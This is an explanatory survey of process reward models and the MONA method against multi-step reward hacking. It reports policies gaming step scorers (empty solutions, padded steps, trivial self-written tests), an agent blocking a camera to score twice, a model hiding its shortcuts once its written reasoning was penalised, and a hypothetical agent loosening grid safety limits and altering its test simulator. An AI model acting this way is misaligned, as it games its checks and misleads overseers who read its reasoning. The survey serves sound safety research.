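Many process reward models estimate how likely a solution is to reach the right final answer after a given step, rather than judging the step itself. Human step labels are expensive, so developers often take a partial solution, have a language model finish it many times, and count how often the final answer is right. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the latest step gets 0.75. This score estimates a Q-value, the expected result of taking the step and then continuing as that language model would.

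*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step can be wrong even though a correct answer is still reachable from it. For example, a solver who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and notices the slip two lines later can still finish correctly. A valid step can also have a low chance of leading to a correct answer if it begins a hopeless calculation. The two kinds of score agree on solutions where mistakes go uncorrected and valid steps lead towards a correct answer, but they can disagree on others.

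Once trained, both kinds are action-scored signals, but they differ in what they learned to predict.

### Early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two forms of supervision on grade-school word problems. Final-answer error rates were similar, but process supervision led to fewer solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Checking only the final answers would not reveal this difference.

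Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a larger comparison at OpenAI on MATH, a much harder set of problems. They fine-tuned all their large models from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. One model, the generator, stayed fixed throughout and wrote solutions with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current process model had rated highly, because each contained at least one mistake the model had missed.

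The researchers used step labels only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision therefore show that every step is right. For a wrong solution, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while the step labels also show where the first one is. This extra information is large on hard problems. If 95% of solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong provides about 0.07 bits, while learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake provides 3.3 bits.

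Each reward model then picked one solution from as many as 1,860 for each of 500 held-out problems. The process model's choices were right 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The process model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

The two models had trained on different data, however. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large, and some of its labels were misleading because flawed reasoning can produce a right answer. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and used the large process model in place of human labellers. They trained the small reward models on identical solutions, giving each model one of three kinds of label. Step labels from the large model worked best at every data size. Its whole-solution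 labels came second, ahead of labels from checking the answer. Right answers reached by flawed reasoning therefore explain only part of the outcome models' disadvantage.

The same experiments suggest why the 2022 study found no difference in final answers. A small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. As the process models' data grew, they outperformed the outcome models.

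To test the methods outside the training distribution, the researchers used 234 questions from exams published after they had compiled the pretraining data. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Outcome model | Process model | Majority vote | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 60 |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 45 |
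| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% | 84 |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% | 234 |

The process model did best on every exam. The outcome model did worse than majority voting on three of the four exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC competition problems.

The problems in these exams were new, but the same generator produced all the solutions. Picking the best of 100 raises no solution's probability more than a hundredfold, so the coverage ratio is at most 100. Lightman and colleagues describe the shift as modest, and they deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Their results are good evidence that a process model can judge a language model's ordinary solutions to new problems, but they provide no evidence about solutions from a policy trained on the process model's scores.

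### Recovering step rewards from totals

Checking an answer is cheap and labelling steps is expensive, so it would be useful to recover step rewards from totals alone. Jia and colleagues prove that this needs surprisingly little extra data under certain conditions. In their setting, a reference policy produces n trajectories of H steps each, and the learner sees only each trajectory's total reward R. The learner considers N candidate reward functions and picks the one, r̂, that minimises

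Σ [r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R]²

where the outer sum is over trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies, up to a constant factor,

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √[C_step · log(N/δ) / n]

J(π) is the expected total of the true rewards under π, and J_r̂(π) is the expected total of the fitted rewards. C_step is the largest factor by which π raises the probability of any state–action pair compared with the reference policy.

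The coverage ratio for whole trajectories can be far larger than C_step. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions that lead to the same next state, and the reference policy chooses between them at random. A policy that always takes the first action is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the reference policy to produce that trajectory. But it is only twice as likely to reach each state–action pair along the way, so C_step is 2.

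Trajectory coverage had seemed necessary because errors on individual steps can cancel out. A fitted reward could overrate step 3 by 5 points, underrate step 8 by 5 points, and still match every total in the data. A new policy could then take the overrated step and avoid the underrated one.

The proof rules this out for states that the reference policy visits often. Suppose two routes lead into such a state, with accumulated errors of a₁ and a₂, and two routes lead out, with errors of b₁ and b₂. What follows a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so all four combinations occur in the data. If a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₁ are both close to 0, then a₁ and a₂ must be close, and by the same argument so must b₁ and b₂. The accumulated error at a state the policy visits often is therefore nearly the same whichever route the agent took.

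An error of this kind is potential shaping, as described in the first section, with the accumulated error as the potential Φ. It cancels along the new policy's trajectories as it did along the old ones. This may not hold at some rarely visited states, but the new policy reaches them at most C_step times as often as the reference policy did.

Jia and colleagues also study step rewards estimated from continuations. Take any policy μ, and let A^μ be its advantages. The expected return of another policy π is then

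J(π) = J(μ) + average over π's trajectories of [A^μ(s₁, a₁) + … + A^μ(s_H, a_H)]

J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy that collects the largest total advantage also has the largest true return. The advantages of any policy, even a poor one, can therefore serve as an optimal process reward. If a developer can only estimate the advantages, the possible loss grows with the estimation error, the number of steps and the coverage required.

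Q-values have no such guarantee, because adding them up counts the same reward repeatedly, as it did in the corridor. Process models built from continuations produce Q-values, such as the 0.75 in the earlier example. If the success rate before that step was 0.80, the step's advantage is −0.05. A developer who plans to add up step scores should use the advantage.

### What the bound assumes

The bound on fitted rewards holds only if one of the N candidates is the true reward, the totals are accurate, and the trajectories came from a fixed reference policy. Most importantly, C_step must be finite, which excludes any policy that takes a step the reference policy never took. The totals don't constrain the reward for such a step, just as the reward for the robot's cellar was unconstrained.

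Labelling individual steps wouldn't fix this, because labellers can't mark steps that don't appear in the solutions. The theorem compares two ways of labelling the same visited set.

The result is also less useful for language models, because the proof depends on different routes reaching the same state, and in text only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Jia and colleagues note that step coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage, which removes the exponential saving. Their result is more useful in settings such as robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position.

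### Two claims that step labels have a large advantage

Two works from 2026 claim that process supervision can need much less data than outcome supervision. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) compares a chain of reasoning to a production line that inspects its products only at the end. A bad step changes the probabilities of what comes next, but each later step shrinks this difference by a factor η below 1. The number of samples needed to tell from outcomes alone whether a step was good therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps after it.

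One example is a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers. The calculation treats a fault as detectable by final tests while nΔ²ηᵈ is at least 1, where n is the number of wafers, Δ² is the initial signal strength, η is the fraction of the signal left after each stage, and d is the number of stages after the fault. With Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, final tests can reveal faults at most about 47 stages back, so the process needs at least one intermediate check. With η = 0.90, the limit is 72 stages and final tests are enough.

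Running more continuations from the same step helps only up to a point. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five.

Emadi notes that this setting is outside the scope of Jia and colleagues' theorem because the coverage needed grows exponentially with length. A small change to the 20-step example shows how that can happen. Suppose each step has one right and one wrong action, the reference policy chooses at random, and the final answer is right only if every action was right. The state now has to record whether the agent has made a mistake. A policy that always acts correctly takes the right last action with no earlier mistakes on every attempt, whereas the reference policy does so about once in a million attempts. C_step therefore rises from 2 to about a million, although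 the two policies choose their actions with the same probabilities as before.

The two works also use different step labels. Jia and colleagues' labels are the terms that add up to the total reward. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, every step label before the last is 0, and the labels together contain no more information than the answer does. Emadi's labels record whether each step is valid. In the 20-step example, someone who marks steps this way could identify the right first action from a handful of attempts, long before any attempt produces a right answer. Totals can therefore be nearly as useful as their terms even if judgements of validity are far more useful than final answers.

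The second claim concerns verifiers, which decide whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that learning a verifier from outcome labels takes more examples by a factor of about n/log n for chains of n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The claim applies when two generators can produce the same final answers through different reasoning. Guo reports a measured factor of 4.8 on MATH.

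The theorem of Jia and colleagues allows the two kinds of supervision to differ by factors polynomial in the number of steps, and Guo points out that n/log n is well within that allowance because it is smaller than n. However, the two error bounds in Guo's theorem don't produce the claimed ratio. The upper bound for process supervision and the lower bound for outcome supervision both have the form d·n/T times a logarithm, where d measures the complexity of the generators and T is the number of examples. For large T the two logarithms are nearly equal. The exact rate is therefore doubtful, though the measured factor doesn't depend on it.

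### Outcome labels that teach a model to judge steps

These results apply to learners whose only information about steps comes from the labels. Pretraining already gives a language model a good deal of mathematical knowledge, and training on outcome labels can get it to use that knowledge. Fan and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning about a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and then predict whether the final answer was correct. During training, the reward depended only on that last prediction.

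ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved its score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter process model, trained on step labels from continuations and a stronger model, scored 78.3.

The researchers explain this with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning contains about the correctness of the steps. It contains at least

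H(outcome | first reading) − H(error rate) − H(outcome | steps, first reading)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the model writes any reasoning, and the second reflects how often its final prediction is wrong. The third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the correctness of every step were known. If these are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

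A model should therefore learn less about steps from outcome labels when the steps don't determine the outcome. On tasks where a language model uses tools, the same training raised the model's average accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%, which fits this prediction.

Outcome labels were much less effective without written reasoning, so how a model turns text into a score again matters as much as the labels do. With the same starting model and the same number of labelled solutions, Fan and colleagues' method scored 77.7 on ProcessBench, while ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from log ratios like those in the previous section, scored 26.7.

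### Training a policy on step scores

Developers want step scores for training because answer checks often provide no signal. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution in the group is wrong, they all score 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. For a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time, all the solutions are wrong in 92% of groups of eight. Step scores can still distinguish promising wrong solutions from hopeless ones.

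In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, with step scores as the only reward. They used two public process models to produce the scores. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success after each step, and the researchers used its last estimate as the reward. The Qwen model checks for mistakes, and they used its lowest step score.

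With the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to stop after a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

In ordinary solutions, having no wrong steps and solving the problem nearly always go together, so a scorer that looks only for mistakes appears to measure both. An empty solution contains no mistakes but doesn't solve the problem, so the scorer would not penalize it.

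The Skywork policy failed differently, by writing elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much of its reward came from style, the researchers had another language model rephrase its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so the wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing but reflected little improvement in mathematics, since accuracy stayed near zero.

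In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. Such a test can show that style has little effect on scores for the solutions tested, but not that this will hold for styles that emerge during training.

The experiment was a severe test, since a model this small can rarely solve an AIME problem and even a perfect step scorer would have had few correct solutions to reinforce. But the scorer also made an error that the model's size doesn't explain, which was to give an empty solution full marks.

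In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found a similar failure on easier problems. They trained models on the MATH problems, using the product of the Qwen scorer's step scores as the reward. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 14.2% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% after training on answer checks. With 7 billion parameters, the two results were almost the same, at 61.0% and 61.7%. The damage therefore depends on the policy as well as the scorer.

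Scoring the solutions with a second process model, Math-Shepherd, helps show what the policy had learned. The VeriGate row in the table is for the researchers' own method, described below.

| Reward used in training | Qwen score | Math-Shepherd score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Qwen step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the product did well only when judged by the scorer used in its training. The two scorers weren't interchangeable to begin with, so comparing the rows is more informative than reading either one alone. VeriGate got a better score from the second model, but that didn't mean it produced more correct answers.

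VeriGate uses answer checks whenever a group contains both right and wrong solutions, and step scores only when every solution is wrong. It also scores each step relative to the average for that problem, so a habit that raises all the scores equally is not rewarded. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 41.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 34.0% when trained without the switch to answer checks.

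The method still relies on step scores where they are least reliable, because it uses them for groups with no right answers, which mostly come from hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen scores matched correctness reasonably well on the standard MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low.

These experiments mainly compare a computed signal with a learned one, so they do not show that scoring answers is safer than scoring steps in general. The answer check is computed and stays correct however unusual the solution is, except when a solution reaches the right answer by luck. The process models are neural networks that extrapolate. Learned outcome models extrapolate too, and Gao and colleagues showed that policies also overoptimise them. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly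 rewards reasoning that people endorse. That argument applies to people's judgements of steps, but a policy trained on a process model gets only predictions of those judgements.

### How the combination rule changes the failure

In *ScalePRM* (December 2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues used a language model that writes an assessment of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways to turn these judgements into a reward, and two led to opposite failures.

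The first formula was

0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × (overall verdict)

Policies learned to break simple operations into many small steps. A wrong solution with three correct steps out of four gets a reward of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the policy splits those three steps into fifteen, the reward rises to 0.4 × 15/16 = 0.375, though the solution is still wrong. Training reward rose steadily, but this formula gave the worst test accuracy of those tried.

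The second formula gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution was worth only 0.1, while a solution written as a single step could earn the full 1. Without a penalty for doing so, policies put their entire solution into one step.

Other rules have their own weaknesses. If someone adds m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average of r, the overall average changes by

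m(u − r) / (k + m)

which is positive whenever the new steps score above the old average. The lowest score can't rise this way, because the worst step is still there. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, derived this and tested it on the Qwen scorer. They searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. Added steps did this in 44 cases when they averaged the step scores and in one case when they took the lowest. But taking the lowest is also the rule under which Tiwari and colleagues' policy wrote an empty solution. A product has a mild version of the same problem, since 30 steps at 0.98 have a product of 0.55, compared with 0.82 for ten.

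| Combination rule | What can raise the reward without better mathematics |
|---|---|
| Average, or share of correct steps | Adding easy steps |
| Each step divided by the number of steps | Writing everything as one step |
| Lowest score | Making no claims |
| Product | Using fewer steps |

All these rules can rank ordinary solutions sensibly when most solutions have a similar number of steps. During training, the policy determines how many steps each solution has, so the step counts stop being similar.

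Finding and repairing such weaknesses one by one gives limited assurance. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cases tested can't bound the error in the worst untested case. In their simulation of 576 kinds of weakness, after 96% had been repaired, the worst remaining one was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. A guarantee requires assuming that similar cases have similar errors, and running enough tests that every possible case is similar to a tested one. Nobody has a measure of similarity for written mathematics that would support such a guarantee.

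Step judgements can still improve training when the reward leaves less room for such changes. Rahman and colleagues averaged 41.1% accuracy across MATH-500 and two AIME papers by rewarding only the overall verdict, subject to rules about format, compared with 38% by training on answer checks. Their best result, 44.0%, came from a method that also avoided rewarding wrong steps in good solutions and penalising right steps in bad ones. AIME papers are short, so a few questions could account for gaps of this size, but the overall-verdict reward also averaged higher across six tests, at 47.4% compared with 43.9% for answer checks.

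The written assessments seem to have mattered more than the step labels. A judge that labeled the steps but wrote no assessments produced a policy with 34.0% accuracy, hardly better than the 33.5% from a judge that gave only a verdict.

### A penalty on what a model writes

A process reward model scores the reasoning a policy writes down, but a policy can change its writing without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which this happened after a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

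A penalty can target taking a shortcut or mentioning one. If a model mentions every shortcut it takes, both penalties affect the same solutions, and the training record can't be used to tell which one was applied. The penalties differ only when the model takes a shortcut without mentioning it.

Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by 1 and the penalty is 2.

| Behaviour | Penalty on taking | Penalty on mentioning |
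|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | −1 | −1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | −1 | +1 |

Under either penalty, a solution that openly takes a shortcut scores lower than one that takes none. The best policy under a penalty on taking shortcuts is to avoid them, but under a penalty on mentioning them it is to take them silently. Training can therefore produce behaviour on which the two penalties disagree, even though they agreed on most of the original behaviour.

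The starting share of 11.2% means that the model already took some shortcuts silently. As with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, training may only have made an existing behaviour more common.

The change also makes the problem harder to detect. Someone monitoring the run by reading the model's reasoning would have seen far fewer shortcuts and could easily have concluded that the penalty was working. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

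## Rewarding approval of an action or its observed results: the MONA experiments

Even when every step is scored, ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its own, so a policy can learn an early step whose only benefit is to make later rewards easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing the credit for later rewards. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on a score for that action. An overseer, either a person or another model, includes in the score a forecast of how useful the action will be later.

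MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return in a way the designer wouldn't want by taking at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient.

### The two objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected value of [γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. MONA looks for the action that maximises

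r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. This amounts to adding approval to the reward and setting the discount factor to 0.

An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. If the approval equals the discounted optimal value of the next state, the immediate reward plus the approval is the optimal Q-value. Q-values failed as a reward in the corridor because the agent added them up across steps. A MONA agent only picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval comes from an expert's value function, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state, so unlike imitation, the method can improve on the expert.

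Both proofs measure success by the reward the agent receives. If that reward has a loophole and the approval exactly equals the optimal value under that reward, a MONA agent will exploit the loophole as fully as an ordinary agent would. Short-sighted training is therefore not enough for safety. The approval must also come from someone who wouldn't choose the loophole.

### Which future states an agent has an incentive to control

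Farquhar and colleagues compare the two methods using causal influence diagrams, where an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if arrows lead from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards choosing that action.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state. Each state affects a reward, and all these rewards count toward the agent's objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has a control incentive over those two and the state its action directly affects, but over nothing later.

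The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also describes what training rewards, and that reward doesn't fully determine what a policy does. A policy might have learned a hack before this training began, or it might set one up by accident because the first step looks good. The researchers give a small decision problem in which an agent that plans one step ahead earns a reward of 91 and an agent that plans two steps ahead earns −91. Since a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, they couldn't prove in general that a short horizon rules out multi-step hacks.

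### Writing tests and then passing them

The first experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on a two-step task. The agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, then wrote code to solve the problem. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of this reward.

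The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code.

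After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For a function that capitalises the first and last letters of every word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences, single letters and a lone space. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its only test was 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its code returned a constant. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function.

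Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA produced code that did better on high-quality tests the agent hadn't written.

A simplified calculation that ignores discounting and the length penalty shows how the credit differs. Suppose the agent's code passes 80% of a varied set of tests and all of a set that repeats one trivial test, and the grader gives both sets full marks.

| Tests | Weighted grade | Reward for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
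|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In this example, MONA gives the varied tests the same credit as the other set, so training doesn't push the agent away from the tests it already tends to write. The MONA agent did try multi-step hacks, but training didn't reinforce them. A model that started out writing trivial tests might well have kept doing so, because the grader ignored coverage.

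### Blocking a camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. A 4 × 4 grid contains an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and −0.01 for each step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. The run ends early if a camera at the other end of the bottom row detects a box going into the hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The intended reward, which the agent never receives, is −1 for the second box.

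Suppose it takes 6 steps to push in one box, and 18 to block the camera and push in both. The first plan returns 0.94. The second returns 1.82 by the measured reward but −0.18 by the intended one. An agent that plans only 6 steps ahead can find the first plan but not the second.

The researchers computed policies with value iteration, which let them set exactly how many steps ahead the agent plans. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. For the approval, they calculated the value of each state under a policy that does the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

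With noiseless approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, and agents learned to block the camera more often as their horizons grew. Noise made the one-step agent fail at the task more often, so good performance required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave good performance without any hacking. With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval (a noise standard deviation of 0.9).

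The safe horizon also depends on how long the hack takes. In a version where blocking the camera required two or three boxes, agents began to hack only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know what the hacks are can't calculate the safe horizon and has to make a conservative guess.

The methods differed in the same way when the researchers trained neural networks with a standard algorithm. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the rates from the original study's released data.

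| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped doing this in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore reverse a hack as well as prevent one when the approval favours the intended behaviour. But the approval in this experiment was unusually good, because it came from a policy that already did exactly what the designer wanted.

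### Hacking returns when approval depends on results

MONA requires the overseer to judge an action without observing its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when this requirement is broken, using a separate two-step task. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and they used the result as the approval for that step. Training still optimised only one step at a time, and the agent's own later actions did not affect the approval. The multi-step hack returned anyway, because the agent learned to word its first step so that the frozen model would respond in the way that scored best.

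The same thing would happen in the simplified test-writing example if the approval for a set of tests were the score that a frozen copy of the model got on them. If the copy did as well as the agent, the varied tests would receive approval of 0.8 and the trivial ones 1.0, so even an agent that optimised a single step would write trivial tests. In the causal diagram, a path would run from the action through later states to the approval, which would restore the incentive to control those states.

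Scoring an action as the agent takes it is therefore not enough. The step-level reward models in the previous section also score actions, but many were trained on how continuations turned out. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this kind of feedback for MONA. They list six ways to form approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
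| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
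| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Observes the agent's real results | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method, and the frozen model resembles the fourth. The order of the others rests on argument, not measurement.

### Why the two signals extrapolate differently

Approval and outcome scores can agree about nearly everything an agent does early in training, because tests that look sensible usually are sensible and code that passes varied tests usually works. The scores diverge when the agent tries something new.

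An outcome score rewards any route to a high-scoring result, even if nobody considered that result when choosing the score. For example, the share of tests passed is a fair measure of code when the tests are varied, but not when they are all the same. Ordinary training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which can include states where nobody has checked the score.

Approval rewards a new action only if the overseer can foresee some benefit from it. An overseer who expects one box to go in the hole sees pushing a box in front of the camera as a wasted move, so the agent gains nothing by it, even if the overseer has never thought of blocking the camera as a danger. Helpful actions also go unrewarded if the overseer can't foresee their benefit, much as a negative default kept the corridor agent away from both the short cut and the false goal.

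This protection fails if the overseer approves actions they don't understand, which could happen when a learned model gives the approval. Even if each action seems sensible to the overseer, fifty of them can lead the agent to a state the overseer has never encountered, where their next forecast may be no better than a guess.

### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent errors that take only one step. In the test-writing task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers from a list. Similarly, a chatbot can earn reward by flattering its user in a single response. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such errors are often easier to detect than multi-step ones. They advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can still judge accurately, but for an agent far more capable than its overseer, that step may have to be very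 small.

MONA's other drawback is the loss of good plans that nobody foresees. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because its value surprised human experts. In Go, missing the move would have no benefit, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. They recommend the method for cases where outcome measures are unreliable and people can't check the agent's steps well enough to catch a hack. In 2025 they considered it unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward.

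### Learning the approval from examples

Real overseers won't have an exact value function like the one in Camera Dropbox. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on sample trajectories. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

None of the learned versions led to the strong hacking that ordinary training produced, but the agents mostly failed at the task, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. In the best reported run, the agent did not hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until time runs out.

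That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most of the results come from a single random seed. Longer training might restore good performance or bring back the hacking. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise hacking.

### When pursuing outcomes ends in catastrophe

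Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a mathematical model to study the danger of scoring outcomes. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only the outcome and *deontological* if it scores the actions directly. In their model, a designer fixes a consequentialist proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

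They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between two reference values. The upper value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained neural network. The lower value is roughly the true reward a highly capable agent gets when it pursues a reward unrelated to those wishes.

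Simple or random behaviour is safe in this model because the researchers assume that the first value is well above the second. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Random edits would rarely get past review, but a very capable agent rewarded for reducing the number of outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a gap. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and an agent with an unrelated goal could undo that work.

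The theorem has two further conditions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing one reveals nothing about another.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

To keep performance at or above the threshold t, the proxy must then contain at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the lower reference value. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The largest of these averages is p.

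A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of outcomes and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The proxy therefore has to identify good outcomes in many groups. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a 50% chance of a safe result, the proxy must contain an average of at least 2.33 bits of information per group. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least 2,330 bits.

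How demanding this is depends on numbers nobody has measured. With the same percentages and p equal to one in a billion, the proxy needs about 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it could really need millions or billions of terabytes, but only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than 1%. They may be that rare, since almost any random rearrangement of a power grid would stop it from working.

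Weaker optimisation can avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the upper reference value if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to the best uninformed policies. The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that these uninformed policies differ in true value. Gao and colleagues measured a similar pattern, in which gold reward rose and then fell.

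The theorem as stated covers only rewards that depend on the outcome alone, so it doesn't apply to objectives based on approval of actions. This doesn't prove that such objectives are safe, and the exemption depends on how the agent uses the approval. In the theorem's model, an outcome can be a full record of what happened. If that record includes the agent's actions, the total approval over a run is itself a score for an outcome, and an agent that maximises the total has a consequentialist objective. MONA stays outside the theorem by optimising each action's approval separately. If the overseer bases approval on the agent's real results, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and loses the exemption.

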